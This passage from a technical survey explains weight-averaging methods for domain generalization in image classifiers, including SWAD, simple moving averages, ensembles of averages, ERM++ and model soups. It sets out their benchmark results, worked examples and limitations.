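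N_s and N_e are patience settings, counted in validation measurements rather than training steps, which keep a single noisy measurement from starting or ending the average. Cha and colleagues chose N_s = 3 and N_e = 6 on PACS and used them on every dataset. They set the tolerance r to 1.2 on VLCS and 1.3 on the other four datasets. They measured the validation loss every 50 steps on VLCS, every 500 on DomainNet and every 100 on the rest.

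Suppose twelve measurements of the validation loss are 0.90, 0.60, 0.50, 0.52, 0.55, 0.58, 0.66, 0.67, 0.70, 0.71, 0.72 and 0.75. The third loss, 0.50, is the first that neither of the next two improves on, so averaging starts there. With r = 1.3, the threshold is 1.3 × 0.50 = 0.65. The seventh loss, 0.66, is the first of six in a row above the threshold, so averaging stops at the seventh measurement. If the measurements are 100 steps apart, SWAD averages the 401 sets of weights from step 300 through step 700. The tolerance is meant to include some weights from after the validation loss reaches its low point.

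The pseudocode in the appendix gives a different result. It multiplies r by the mean of the first N_s losses from the start point, not by the first loss alone, and ends the average one measurement earlier, just before the run of high losses. In the example, the mean of 0.50, 0.52 and 0.55 is 0.523, which raises the threshold.

| Version of the rule | Threshold at r = 1.3 | Measurements covered | Threshold at r = 1.2 | Measurements covered |
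|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main text | 0.650 | third to seventh | 0.600 | third to seventh |
| Appendix | 0.680 | third to twelfth | 0.628 | third to sixth |

At r = 1.3, only the last four losses exceed the appendix's threshold, so averaging would go on past the twelfth measurement if training continued. Anyone reimplementing SWAD from the paper has to choose between the two versions or consult the released code.

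SWAD requires little extra computation. Cha and colleagues keep the batch normalization statistics of the pretrained network fixed, so the averaged network needs no extra pass over the data. Measuring the validation loss more often makes training 1.07 times as long on PACS and 1.27 times as long on DomainNet, by their estimate. The validation data determine the start and end of averaging and the tolerance, although Cha and colleagues describe SWAD as free of model selection because it returns one network instead of a list of checkpoints to choose from.

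### How large is the gain?

SWAD's average accuracy is 66.9%, which is 3.6 points above the ERM figure published with DomainBed. Cha and colleagues also trained ERM themselves, with a smaller and better-chosen range of hyperparameters, and reached 64.2%, which is 2.7 points below SWAD.

| Dataset | ERM, published | ERM, rerun | SWA, constant rate | SWAD | CORAL + SWAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 85.5 | 84.2 | 86.9 | 88.1 | 88.3 |
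| VLCS | 77.5 | 77.3 | 76.6 | 79.1 | 78.9 |
| OfficeHome | 66.5 | 67.6 | 69.3 | 70.6 | 71.3 |
| TerraIncognita | 46.1 | 47.8 | 49.2 | 50.0 | 51.0 |
| DomainNet | 40.9 | 44.0 | 45.9 | 46.5 | 46.8 |
| Average | 63.3 | 64.2 | 65.6 | 66.9 | 67.3 |

The smaller figure is fairer, mainly because of DomainNet. Cha and colleagues trained on that dataset for 15,000 steps instead of 5,000 because the shorter runs had not converged. Longer training alone improved ERM by 3.1 points, more than half of SWAD's apparent 5.6-point gain there. SWAD still beat the rerun baseline on all five datasets, by margins ranging from 1.8 points on VLCS to 3.9 on PACS. Its standard errors over three repetitions were at most 0.3.

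Ordinary SWA raises the average from 64.2% to 65.6%, about half of the total improvement, and SWAD's changes add the remaining 1.3 points. On VLCS, though, SWA does worse than either version of ERM, as one would expect if it averages overfitted weights.

SWAD's gain on PACS depends strongly on the target domain. It beat the rerun ERM by 3.6 points on art, 6.3 on cartoons and 5.9 on sketches, but scored 97.3% on photos, against 97.4% for ERM. Photos are the easiest target for a network pretrained on ImageNet, so they leave little room for improvement. On VLCS, SWAD was clearly worse than the rerun ERM on one domain, the LabelMe photos, where it scored 63.3% against 64.7%.

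SWAD does not change the training objective, so developers can combine it with other methods. With CORAL, which matches feature statistics across the source domains, it reached an average of 67.3%, the highest in the study. Cha and colleagues report this as a gain of 2.8 points over CORAL alone, but their CORAL figure for DomainNet again comes from the published shorter runs. On the other four datasets, the gain averages about 2 points. SWAD combined with SAM reached only 65.5%, less than SWAD alone.

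A falling learning rate might have produced some of the same benefit. *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?* notes that averaging reduces the noise in the weights and may act as a substitute for lowering the learning rate. This substitution cannot fully explain the results of Izmailov and colleagues, because their ordinary runs already used a falling rate. The possibility is more serious on DomainBed, because Cha and colleagues report no ERM runs with a falling rate for comparison.

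### Dense sampling and the choice of window

Cha and colleagues removed SWAD's changes one at a time on PACS and VLCS to find out which ones matter. They trained on 60% of the source data instead of the usual 80%, leaving 20% for an in-domain test. SWAD's accuracy on PACS is therefore a point lower here than in the main comparison.

| Weights in the average | PACS | VLCS | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
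| Steps 4,000 to 5,000, every 100th step, cyclical rate | 85.9 | 76.6 | 81.2 |
| Steps 4,000 to 5,000, every 100th step | 86.5 | 76.7 | 81.6 |
| Steps 4,000 to 5,000, every step | 86.6 | 76.9 | 81.7 |
| SWAD's window, every 100th step | 86.5 | 78.0 | 82.2 |
| SWAD's start to step 5,000, every step | 87.1 | 77.6 | 82.4 |
| Window with the best validation accuracy, every step | 86.2 | 78.6 | 82.4 |
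| SWAD | 87.1 | 78.9 | 83.0 |

Averaging every step adds only 0.1 points in the fixed late window but 0.8 points in SWAD's own window. Switching from the fixed window to SWAD's matters more, adding 0.6 points to the sparse average and 1.3 to the dense one, with most of the benefit on VLCS. On PACS, the average was just as accurate when it ran to the last step as when it stopped early. Several of these differences are close to the standard errors, which range from 0.1 to 0.7 points, so the exact ranking is uncertain.

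A simple model helps explain why more checkpoints bring limited gains. Huang, Flinth and Gerken (2026), in *Boosting Data Augmentation with Stochastic Weight Averaging*, approximate the end of training by an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, in which random noise moves the weights around while a steady pull returns them towards the minimum. Weights from neighbouring steps are then nearly the same, so 400 consecutive steps contain much less information than 400 independent samples. Suppose, for example, that the correlation between two sets of weights falls to 37% after 20 steps, to 14% after 40, and so on. Over a stretch of 400 steps, the average of five checkpoints taken 100 steps apart is 0.45 times as far from the minimum as a typical single checkpoint. Averaging every step or every twentieth step reduces this to about 0.31. Beyond a certain density, only a longer stretch of training brings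 the average closer to the minimum. If that minimum is overfitted, getting closer to it may not help on a new domain, which would fit the tiny gain from dense sampling in the late window.

Cha and colleagues also tested an exponential moving average (EMA) on PACS. At every step, it multiplies the old average by 0.99 and adds 1% of the current weights. Its out-of-domain accuracy of 85.5% was not significantly better than ERM's 85.3%, although its in-domain accuracy was significantly higher, at 97.0% compared with 96.6%. Weights from 300 steps earlier keep only about 5% of their original influence, so the average consists mostly of recent weights and overfits as they do. Other decay rates might do better, and the comparison is reported only for PACS.

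Better in-domain accuracy does not explain SWAD's gain. CutMix, which trains on pictures with patches pasted in from other pictures, reached almost the same in-domain accuracy as SWAD (97.6% against 97.7%). Out of domain it scored 83.8%, below ERM and 3.3 points below SWAD. Cha and colleagues take this as evidence that flatness is responsible, but the comparison does not rule out that SWAD does better because it acts like an ensemble of the networks it averages.

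A further experiment trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and tested it on three shifted versions of the data. ImageNet-C adds blur, noise, weather effects and other distortions. The background challenge puts objects against unfamiliar backgrounds. ImageNet-R shows the classes as cartoons, sculptures, toys and other renditions, which makes it the closest of the three to domain generalization.

| Test | ERM | SWA | SWAD |
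|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | 76.5 | 76.9 | 77.0 |
| ImageNet-C error (lower is better) | 57.6 | 56.8 | 55.7 |
| Background challenge accuracy | 8.7 | 10.9 | 11.8 |
| ImageNet-R accuracy | 36.7 | 37.5 | 38.8 |

Here SWAD averaged every step of the last 18 of 90 epochs at a constant learning rate instead of searching for a window, so the experiment tests dense averaging alone. SWAD improved accuracy over ERM by only 0.5 points on ordinary ImageNet but by 2.1 points on ImageNet-R. Cha and colleagues give no standard errors for these figures.

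### The robust-risk bound

Cha and colleagues support their case for flat minima with a theorem that limits the loss on the target domain. It uses the robust loss R_γ(θ), the worst training loss within distance γ of the weights θ. For I source domains D₁, …, D_I and a target domain T, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ,

R_T(θ) < R_γ(θ) + (1/2I) Σᵢ Div(Dᵢ, T) + max_k √[(v_k ln(m/v_k) + ln(N/δ)) / m].

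The loss lies between 0 and 1, and the theorem assumes that the same rule assigns the correct labels in every domain. The three terms on the right have different roles:

- R_γ(θ) is small if the training loss is low and stays low nearby, so this term rewards flatness.
- Div(Dᵢ, T) measures how far source domain i differs from the target. It is twice the largest difference between the probabilities that the two domains give to any one set of inputs, so it runs from 0 to 2.
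- The square root covers the error that comes from having only m training examples. N is the number of small regions needed to cover the whole space of weights, and v_k, the VC dimension, measures how many different labellings the networks in region k can produce.

The proof has two main steps. First, moving from the source domains to the target can raise the loss by at most half the divergence. Second, Cha and colleagues cover the space of weights with N balls of radius γ/2. Any two points in a ball are at most γ apart, so the robust loss at θ is at least as large as the training loss at every point in the same ball. They can then apply a standard statistical bound to each ball and require it to hold for all N balls at once, which produces the ln N in the formula.

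The price is enormous because N grows exponentially with the number of weights d: N = (diameter/γ)^d, where the diameter is that of the whole space of weights. Cha and colleagues do not put numbers into the bound, but the arithmetic is short. Take d = 23 million, a diameter ten times the radius γ, and 10,000 training examples, about the size of PACS. Leaving out v_k and δ, the last term is

√(23,000,000 × ln 10 / 10,000) ≈ 73.

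The bound is therefore larger than 73, which is uninformative because the loss cannot exceed 1. The version in the appendix has 2m instead of m under the root, which lowers the figure to about 51. Reducing the published term to 1 would take about 53 million examples. Increasing γ does not make the bound useful either. With 10,000 examples, γ would have to be within about 0.05% of the full diameter, and R_γ(θ) would then be the worst loss across almost the entire space.

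The divergence term alone can make the bound nearly uninformative. Sketches and photos are so easy to tell apart that some set of pictures contains nearly all the sketches and almost no photos, so Div is close to 2 and the term is close to 1. Ye and colleagues' diversity shift of 0.81 on PACS also suggests that the term is large, because the term is at least as large as the diversity shift. The bound adds flatness and shift as separate terms, so a larger shift does not make flatness more valuable within the bound.

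Cha and colleagues acknowledge a related flaw in their bound. It grows without limit as γ shrinks to zero, because covering the space takes more and more balls. It should instead become the ordinary bound for ERM, since the robust loss becomes the ordinary loss. They attribute the flaw to a loose proof technique, not to the robust loss itself, and note that the theory behind SAM has the same problem.

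A second theorem compares the weights that minimize the robust loss with the best possible weights for the target. It contains the same covering term and is equally loose. SWAD also does not minimize the robust loss, and its algorithm does not use γ. Cha and colleagues call SWAD a heuristic approximation. The theorems therefore give a reason to search for flat minima but cannot explain a gain of 2.7 points.

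### How flat are the solutions?

The evidence that SWAD finds flat minima is empirical. On PACS, Cha and colleagues took the weights found by each method, moved them a distance γ in 100 random directions, and averaged the change in loss:

F_γ(θ) = E[R(θ + Δ) − R(θ)], with ‖Δ‖ = γ.

A lower value means a flatter solution. The paper computes this measure for many values of γ, on both the source and target domains. (The printed formula refers to weights whose length exceeds that of θ by γ, but the description shows that the points lie on a sphere around θ.) SWAD found the flattest solutions in every case, and SWA and SAM found flatter solutions than ERM on average.

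The SWAD paper also maps the loss on planes through three checkpoints of an ERM run, at steps 2,500, 3,500 and 4,500. The checkpoints lay near the edge of a flat region in the training loss. Their average lay near the middle of that region and also near the middle of the low region in the target loss. This supports the picture of displaced minima, at least on those planes.

The theorem concerns the worst direction, whereas the measurement averages over random directions. The two can differ greatly in a large network. Suppose the loss rises as ½kx² along one direction and is flat along all the others. A displacement of length γ along the steep direction raises the loss by ½kγ². In a random direction, the expected rise is ½kγ²/d, because the displacement is spread over all d dimensions. With d = 23 million, a sharp direction could have almost no effect on the average. Cha and colleagues chose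 the average because a finite sample gives an unbiased estimate of it but not of the worst case.

As a further argument for flatness, the SWAD paper reports that the methods rank in the same order by average accuracy over the five datasets and by flatness on PACS: SWAD first, followed by SWA, SAM and ERM. With only four kinds of method, this is weak evidence, and the accuracy order changes on individual datasets. On VLCS, SAM was best at 79.4%, ahead of SWAD (79.1%) and ERM (77.5%), while both forms of SWA scored below 77%. On TerraIncognita, SAM reached only 43.3%, below ERM's 46.1%. The flatness order may also have differed on these datasets, but the paper measured flatness only on PACS.

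### Recent uses

Researchers still use averaging along a training run, often in a simplified form. *Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (2025) applies SWAD to domain adaptation, which allows unlabelled target data. The base method trains the network to classify source pictures while making its features hard to tell apart by domain. On four pairs of OfficeHome domains, SWAD improved the base method's accuracy by 1.2 points to 60.4%. A method that seeks flatness only for the classification loss reached 61.6%. Averaging cannot target that loss alone, because both parts of the training objective change the same weights. The experiment averaged weights only every 400 steps, so it did not test dense averaging.

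Huang and colleagues study plain SWA as an alternative to an ensemble that takes less compute, for networks that should respect a symmetry, such as giving a rotated picture the same label. For networks of infinite width, they show that SWA on augmented data improves this consistency by more than its gain in accuracy would suggest, and they support the result with experiments on images and graphs. The result does not directly apply to shifts such as photos to sketches, which are much less regular than rotations.

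*PairCLIP-SWA* (2026) fine-tunes OpenCLIP, a model pretrained on images and text, with plain SWA to detect deepfakes from varied sources. Its detector outperformed an earlier one by 2.58 points. This is weak evidence for averaging, because it comes from a single run and the paper also used the evaluation data to select the model and its decision threshold.

*Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains the comparison closest to the original benchmark. Liu and colleagues trained five methods, including ERM and CORAL, with each OfficeHome domain as the target in turn, for 180 runs in total. Their approximation of SWAD averages checkpoints saved every 100 steps. After they recomputed the batch normalization statistics, the averaged networks were more accurate and better calibrated on the target domain, on average, than the checkpoints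 with the highest source-validation accuracy. Liu and colleagues caution that the comparison does not reproduce SWAD exactly or isolate the effect of averaging.

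## Moving averages and the noise in choosing a checkpoint

A training run produces many checkpoints, and the developer usually picks the one with the highest accuracy on held-out source data. This works only if checkpoints that do better on the source domains also do better on the target domain, and within a single run this correlation is often weak. In *Ensemble of Averages*, Arpit, Wang and colleagues (2022) found that target accuracy varied widely within each training run on TerraIncognita, while validation accuracy changed little.

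They measured the link with Spearman's rank correlation. It ranks the n checkpoints by validation accuracy, ranks them again by target accuracy, and compares the two orders. Without ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a checkpoint's two ranks. The value is 1 if the orders agree completely, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and 0 if they are unrelated. Here is an invented run with four checkpoints:

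| Checkpoint | Validation accuracy (rank) | Target accuracy (rank) | d² |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90.1 (4) | 44 (2) | 4 |
| B | 90.4 (3) | 39 (4) | 1 |
| C | 90.6 (2) | 47 (1) | 1 |
| D | 90.9 (1) | 42 (3) | 4 |

The squared differences add up to 10, so ρ = 1 − 60/60 = 0. The rule picks D, which scores 42% on the target. That is five points below C and one point below the mean of all four, so picking a checkpoint at random would have been slightly better on average.

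### The simple moving average

Arpit and colleagues replace the current weights θ_t with their running mean, the simple moving average (SMA). Up to a starting step t₀, the average is just the current weights. After that,

θ̂_t = ((t − t₀)·θ̂_{t−1} + θ_t) / (t − t₀ + 1).

They set t₀ = 100, so after 5,000 steps the average contains 4,901 sets of weights, all with equal influence. In the exponential average that Cha and colleagues tried on PACS, the early weights soon lose most of their influence. SMA needs memory for one extra copy of the network and almost no extra computation.

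Arpit and colleagues based the early start on an experiment with PACS and TerraIncognita, in which they began averaging at seven different points between step 0 and step 8,000 of 10,000-step runs. Target accuracy generally fell as the start moved later. Starting at step 0 was slightly worse than starting at step 100, probably because the loss is still high at the beginning. Averaging every step, every tenth or every hundredth made little difference, but averaging only every thousandth reduced accuracy on TerraIncognita. These results apply to networks that start from pretrained weights.

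Arpit and colleagues call the method free of hyperparameters in practice, but they looked at target accuracy on two of the benchmark datasets when they studied the start and interval of averaging. Any leak from the target data is probably small, because they used the same values everywhere and describe step 100 as an arbitrary choice, not the best one.

The other change is that the developer measures the accuracy of the averaged network θ̂_t at each validation check, instead of the current network θ_t, and keeps the averaged network that scores best. SMA does not need SWAD's frequent validation of the unaveraged network or its tuned settings. Its average accuracy on the five DomainBed datasets is 66.5%, close to SWAD's 66.9%.

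### How averaging changes the ranking

The table shows the rank correlation between validation and target accuracy on TerraIncognita. Each row uses one camera location as the target. The ensembles combine six separately trained networks, and their validation accuracy is the mean over the members.

| Target location | Single network | Single network, averaged | Ensemble | Ensemble of averaged networks |
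|---|---|---|---|---|
| L100 | 0.21 | 0.90 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| L38 | 0.12 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.95 |
| L43 | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| L46 | 0.03 | 0.52 | 0.08 | 0.61 |

The correlation rose at all four locations for single networks, but for ensembles it fell at L43, from 0.59 to 0.38. Each ensemble figure comes from a single sequence of measurements, so the fall could be due to chance.

Across all five datasets, averaging raised the correlation of single networks for 19 of the 22 target domains. The exceptions were PACS photos, where the correlation fell from 0.09 to −0.38, and two of the photo collections in VLCS. On DomainNet, the correlation reached 1 for all six targets. A correlation of 1 can simply mean that both accuracies rose at every measurement, in which case the rule picks the last checkpoint. Averaging makes this more likely because it smooths the curves.

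Rank correlation also doesn't measure how much accuracy a poor choice of checkpoint loses. Suppose a run has 16 checkpoints whose target accuracies are independent draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 points. On average, the best would be about 3.5 points above the mean. If we treat the values in the table as ordinary correlations, the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy would be 0.4 points above the mean at a correlation of 0.12, and 2.9 points above it at 0.83. If averaging also reduces the standard deviation to 0.5 points, the best checkpoint would be less than a point above the mean, and a poor choice would lose little accuracy.

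Arpit and colleagues varied the length of training on TerraIncognita from 1,000 to 10,000 steps. Without averaging, the selected network's target accuracy fluctuated as training grew longer, but averaging made it more stable.

Averaging does not solve the problem of choosing among separate runs. On PACS and TerraIncognita, the runs with the best validation accuracy were not reliably the best on the target domain, with or without averaging. A developer who has trained six networks therefore has little basis for picking one, which is a reason to combine them.

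### Ensembles of averages

An ensemble of averages combines the averaged networks from several runs. Arpit and colleagues trained six networks for each target domain, with different random seeds, dropout rates, weight decay and splits of the source data. They took the averaged network with the best validation accuracy from each run, averaged the six networks' raw scores, and converted the result into probabilities. The deep ensembles described earlier average probabilities instead. The guarantee about log loss still holds here, because log loss is also a convex function of the raw scores.

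The table gives out-of-domain accuracy in per cent. ERM and the plain ensemble use unaveraged networks.

| Pretrained network and dataset | ERM | SMA | Ensemble of six | Ensemble of averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50: PACS | 84.4 | 87.5 | 87.6 | 88.6 |
| ResNet-50: VLCS | 77.1 | 78.2 | 78.5 | 79.1 |
| ResNet-50: OfficeHome | 66.6 | 70.6 | 70.8 | 72.5 |
| ResNet-50: TerraIncognita | 48.3 | 50.3 | 49.2 | 52.3 |
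| ResNet-50: DomainNet | 43.6 | 46.0 | 47.7 | 47.4 |
| ResNet-50: average | 64.0 | 66.5 | 66.8 | 68.0 |
| ResNeXt-50: average | 67.7 | 71.6 | 71.1 | 72.7 |
| RegNetY-16GF: average | 70.6 | 75.6 | 74.7 | 76.6 |

With ResNet-50, one averaged network did almost as well as an ensemble of six unaveraged ones, with a sixth of the computation at prediction time. An ensemble of averaged networks scored 1.2 points higher than the plain ensemble. Most of this gain came from TerraIncognita and OfficeHome, while the plain ensemble was slightly better on DomainNet.

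The figures for ERM and SMA are means over separate runs, following DomainBed's protocol, so they show what a developer can expect from a typical run, whereas each ensemble figure comes from one predictor built from all six runs. The ensemble figures have no standard error, so the uncertainty in the ensemble's lead is unknown. The ensemble also benefits from more data, because each run holds back a random 20% of the source pictures for validation, but only about 0.006% (0.2⁶) are held back in all six runs.

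The other two networks were pretrained on far more images. ResNeXt-50 has about as many parameters as ResNet-50 but was pretrained on a billion Instagram images as well as ImageNet. RegNetY-16GF has more than three times as many parameters and was pretrained on 3.6 billion images. SMA's gain over ERM grew from 2.5 points with ResNet-50 to 3.9 with ResNeXt-50 and 5.0 with RegNetY-16GF. The ensemble of averages gained 4.0, 5.0 and 6.0 points. RegNetY-16GF differs from ResNeXt-50 in both size and amount of pretraining data, so comparing them cannot separate the effects of the two.

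On RegNetY-16GF, SWAD and SMA improve on their own ERM baselines by similar amounts. SWAD raises the score from 68.0% to 73.2%, a gain of 5.2 points, and SMA raises it from 70.6% to 75.6%, a gain of 5.0. SMA's final score is 2.4 points higher, but the SWAD figures come from an earlier paper with a lower ERM baseline.

Arpit and colleagues argue that the networks along one training run are less functionally diverse than separately trained ones. If they were equally diverse, an average over thousands of steps should clearly beat an ensemble of six networks, and with ResNet-50 it does not. But with the other two pretrained networks, the single averaged network did beat the plain ensemble, so accuracy alone is a poor measure of diversity. Combining averaged networks from separate runs gives a further gain, which shows that separate runs still differ in useful ways.

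### Better models or safer choices?

SMA could raise the benchmark score by producing better networks, or by making it easier to pick a good one. The results for individual domains suggest that the first effect is substantial:

- On DomainNet, validation accuracy already ranked the unaveraged checkpoints well, with correlations between 0.65 and 0.96. Averaging still improved accuracy by 2.4 points.
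- On PACS photos, averaging made the ranking worse but raised accuracy from 94.8% to 97.6%.
- At L46 in TerraIncognita, the correlation rose from 0.03 to 0.52 but accuracy only from 40.2% to 40.5%.

Much of the benefit of weight averaging seems to have nothing to do with domain shift. Arpit and colleagues mixed all the domains of a dataset and divided the pictures at random into training, validation and test sets. The validation set is then a good guide to the test set, so choosing a checkpoint by validation accuracy should cause few errors. Over ten runs, averaging still raised accuracy on PACS from 94.4% to 96.8%, and on OfficeHome from 77.1% to 83.6%. The OfficeHome gain of 6.5 points is larger than the 4.0 points that averaging gained there on unseen domains.

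Oracle selection, which picks the checkpoint with the highest target accuracy, is another way to separate the two effects. If the best unaveraged checkpoint matched the averaged network, the run would already contain good networks and the difficulty would be finding them. Arpit and colleagues' benchmark scores do not settle this because they all rely on source validation. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's oracle results do not either, because their oracle compares only the final checkpoints of runs with different hyperparameters.

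*Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) tests models that recognize people's activities from phone sensor data. Within each 10,000-step run, it compares the checkpoint chosen by source validation with the one that does best on the target (the oracle). In one setting, the ResNet-SE-5 network scored 1.03 points below ERM with source validation and 2.80 points above ERM with the oracle. The study concludes that model selection is a major bottleneck.

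But oracle selection also favors unstable runs. In the example with 16 checkpoints, it adds 3.5 points merely because accuracy fluctuates, and a developer cannot obtain that gain if nothing in the source data predicts the fluctuations. Oracle selection adds less to a smoother run, so averaging could lose to ERM under oracle selection and still give developers the better network.

### What averaging contributes to ERM++

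*ERM++* (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, 2023) combined SMA with other simple improvements to ordinary training. Its single ResNet-50 reached an average of 68.9% on the five datasets, more than the ensemble of averages. One set of experiments removed each component from the full method. Another added components one after another, starting from ERM with batch normalization statistics that adapt during training, which reached 63.7%.

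| Component | What it changes | Accuracy without it | Gain when added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight averaging | Uses SMA from near the start of training | 65.9 | 2.3 |
| Full data | Retrains on the training and validation data together | 67.7 | 0.5 |
| Warm start | Trains only the new final layer at first | 68.7 | 0.8 |
| Automatic length | Sets training length and learning-rate cuts by validation | 68.4 | 0.3 |
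| Stronger start | Uses ImageNet weights trained with heavier augmentation | 67.6 | 1.3 |
| Adaptive batch normalization | Updates the statistics during training | 68.3 | in the starting point |

Averaging contributes the most in both experiments. Removing it lowers the mean accuracy by 3.0 points, although one entry in that row looks like a misprint. The paper lists 72.3% for PACS without averaging, but the row's mean of 65.9% requires 82.3%. If 72.3% were right, the mean would be 63.9% and the drop would be 5.0 points.

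The effect of averaging on VLCS depends on the rest of the method. Adding it to the starting point raised accuracy from 76.9% to 78.5%, but removing it from the full method also raised accuracy, from 78.0% to 79.8%.

ERM++ also suggests that averaging does more than replace a falling learning rate. Its automatic schedule cuts the rate to a tenth when validation performance stops improving, and again at the next plateau. This should leave less noise in the final weights, yet averaging helps at least as much in the full method as in the basic one. The gain also cannot come from ranking checkpoints better, because Teterwak and colleagues retrain on all the source data after setting the length of training, which leaves no validation set for selecting a checkpoint. The last unaveraged network might still be worse by chance, but a persistent gain over several datasets suggests that averaging produces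 better networks.

Teterwak and colleagues suggest that averaging also limits how far fine-tuning moves the network from its pretrained weights, since the average includes weights from early in training. That would fit both the benefit of starting the average early and the larger gains that Arpit and colleagues saw with more pretraining. The choice of pretrained weights matters even more. ResNet-50 weights with 79.0% accuracy on ImageNet led to an average accuracy of 68.4% on the five datasets, while weights with 80.4% accuracy on ImageNet led to only 62.3%.

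Averaging more varied networks did not improve on averaging along one run. On DomainNet, Teterwak and colleagues trained a general network, continued training a separate copy on each source domain, and averaged the copies. This reached 46.1%, compared with 48.0% for averaging along one run and 44.1% for ERM. They suspect that each domain has too little data to train a good specialist.

### Looking for a better selection rule

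Liu and colleagues prove that no rule for choosing a checkpoint from source data, whether it uses validation accuracy or another measurement, can work for every target domain. Suppose two checkpoints classify some picture differently. One possible target domain contains only that picture, labeled with the first checkpoint's answer, and another contains only that picture, labeled with the second's. The source data are the same in both cases, so no rule based on them can choose correctly in both. The proof allows any target domain, however strange, so it leaves open whether a rule could work for realistic shifts.

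Their own rule keeps every checkpoint within 0.5 points of the best source accuracy, then picks the one with the most reliable probabilities on the source data. They tested it on 540 runs of five training methods on PACS, OfficeHome and TerraIncognita, with 51 checkpoints per run. In 391 of the runs, at least two checkpoints fell within that 0.5-point margin, so the leading candidates often differ very little in validation accuracy.

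On OfficeHome and TerraIncognita, the rule improved calibration and log loss on the target domain. The mean change in target accuracy was only 0.21 points, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to 0.50. Individual runs varied much more, and 76 of the 540 runs across all three datasets lost at least one point. The accuracy limit is essential, because when Liu and colleagues dropped it and selected by expected calibration error alone on OfficeHome, they got the untrained checkpoint at step 0 in 94.4% of runs, and mean target accuracy was 2.55%.

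The deepfake study *PairCLIP-SWA* found an unstable run in which even validation accuracy swung by 5.34 points between epochs. The averaged network was never worse on validation than the unaveraged one from the same epoch, and was up to 5.99 points better. On a second set of images, however, the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy, 98.43%, scored only 88.85% on separate test images because it rejected 21.1% of the genuine photos. The final averaged network scored 94.76% on the test, but it ranked last on validation, so a developer choosing by validation accuracy would have discarded it. The study recommends measuring accuracy separately for real and fake images, on data not used to decide when to stop training.

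## Model soups and averaging with a pretrained model

A developer who fine-tunes a pretrained network usually trains many copies with different hyperparameters, keeps the one with the highest validation accuracy and discards the rest. The discarded copies took just as much compute to train, and one of them may well do better on a new domain. In *Model soups*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) proposed averaging the copies' weights instead. The resulting "soup" needs no training beyond the hyperparameter search and, unlike an ensemble, takes no more compute to run than a single copy.

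### Uniform and greedy soups

The uniform soup is the plain average of all the fine-tuned networks. A few bad networks can spoil it, so the main method is the greedy soup:

1. Sort the networks by accuracy on held-out data, best first, and start the soup with the best one.
2. Average the next network with everything already in the soup.
3. Keep the new network if this average is at least as accurate on the held-out data as the soup was without it. Otherwise leave it out for good.
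4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 to the end of the list.

The soup starts from the best network and never accepts a loss, so its validation accuracy cannot be lower than that network's.

Suppose each network has two weights, and its validation accuracy in percent is 80 minus the squared distance of those weights from the best position, (0, 0).

| Network | Weights | Own accuracy | Average to test | Accuracy of the average | Decision |
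|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | 76 | (2, 0) | 76 | start |
| B | (0, 3) | 71 | (1, 1.5) | 76.75 | keep |
| C | (3, 1) | 70 | (1.67, 1.33) | 75.4 | leave out |
| D | (−2, −3) | 67 | (0, 0) | 80 | keep |

D is the least accurate of the four but improves the soup the most, because it balances A and B. The greedy soup reaches 80%, while the uniform soup reaches 79.4%. If D had been at (8, 3), where its accuracy would be 7%, the uniform soup would have fallen to 66.4%, well below A alone. The greedy rule would have left D out and finished at 76.75%.

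### Accuracy on ImageNet and its shifted versions

The main experiments use CLIP, a model pretrained on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned a small version on ImageNet 72 times with random hyperparameters, holding back about 2% of the training pictures to build the greedy soup. They tested on ImageNet and five shifted test sets: newly collected photos of the same classes (ImageNetV2), the renditions of ImageNet-R, sketches (ImageNet-Sketch), objects in varied scenes (ObjectNet), and photos that a ResNet-50 had misclassified (ImageNet-A).

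| Method | ImageNet accuracy | Mean accuracy on the five shifted sets |
|---|---|---|
| Best single network on ImageNet | 80.38 | 47.83 |
| Second-best network | 79.89 | 43.87 |
| Uniform soup of all 72 | 79.97 | 51.45 |
| Greedy soup | 81.03 | 50.75 |
| Ensemble of all 72 | 81.19 | 50.77 |
| Greedy ensemble | 81.90 | 49.44 |

The two best networks differed by only half a point on ImageNet but by four points under shift. The greedy soup, which kept five networks, beat the best single network by 0.7 points on ImageNet and 2.9 under shift. Compared with that same network, the uniform soup was 0.4 points worse on ImageNet but 3.6 points better under shift. The greedy rule selects networks by in-domain accuracy alone, so it can leave out networks that would have helped on a new domain.

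The greedy ensemble, which applies the same rule to averaged outputs, was the most accurate on ImageNet but did worse than both soups under distribution shift. When only two networks were combined, ensembles also tended to do better on ImageNet and soups on the shifted sets. The ranking may change because of spurious features, which are cues that correlate with the label only in the training data.

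Gains were smaller when the individual networks were already very accurate. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned 58 copies of ViT-G, a much larger network pretrained on about three billion images. The greedy soup combined 14 of them and scored 90.94% on ImageNet, against 90.72% for the individual network with the best validation accuracy. Under distribution shift, the soup scored 85.02% and the same individual network scored 84.38%.

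No single network in the pool had a mean above 84.68% under shift, so even perfect selection would not have matched the soup. For BASIC-L, another large model trained on images and text, the soup scored 86.40% under shift, above the 85.63% of the network chosen by validation but slightly below the 86.54% of the best single network in hindsight.

Wortsman and colleagues also derived an approximate formula for when a soup of two networks has a lower loss than their ensemble:

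L_soup − L_ens ≈ (α(1 − α)/2) · [−d²L_soup/dα² + β²·E(Var Δf)].

Here α is the second network's share of the mix, β is a constant that calibrates the soup, and Δf is the difference between the two networks' raw scores. The variance is taken over the classes, weighted by the soup's predicted probabilities, and E averages over inputs. If the loss dips between the two networks, its second derivative is positive and the first term lowers the soup's loss relative to the ensemble's. The second term always raises it, but the effect is small if the networks give similar scores or the soup is confident. With α = ½, β = 1, a second derivative of 0.8 and a variance of 0.4, the soup's loss is about 0.05 lower than the ensemble's. The approximation tracked the measured differences closely except at high learning rates.

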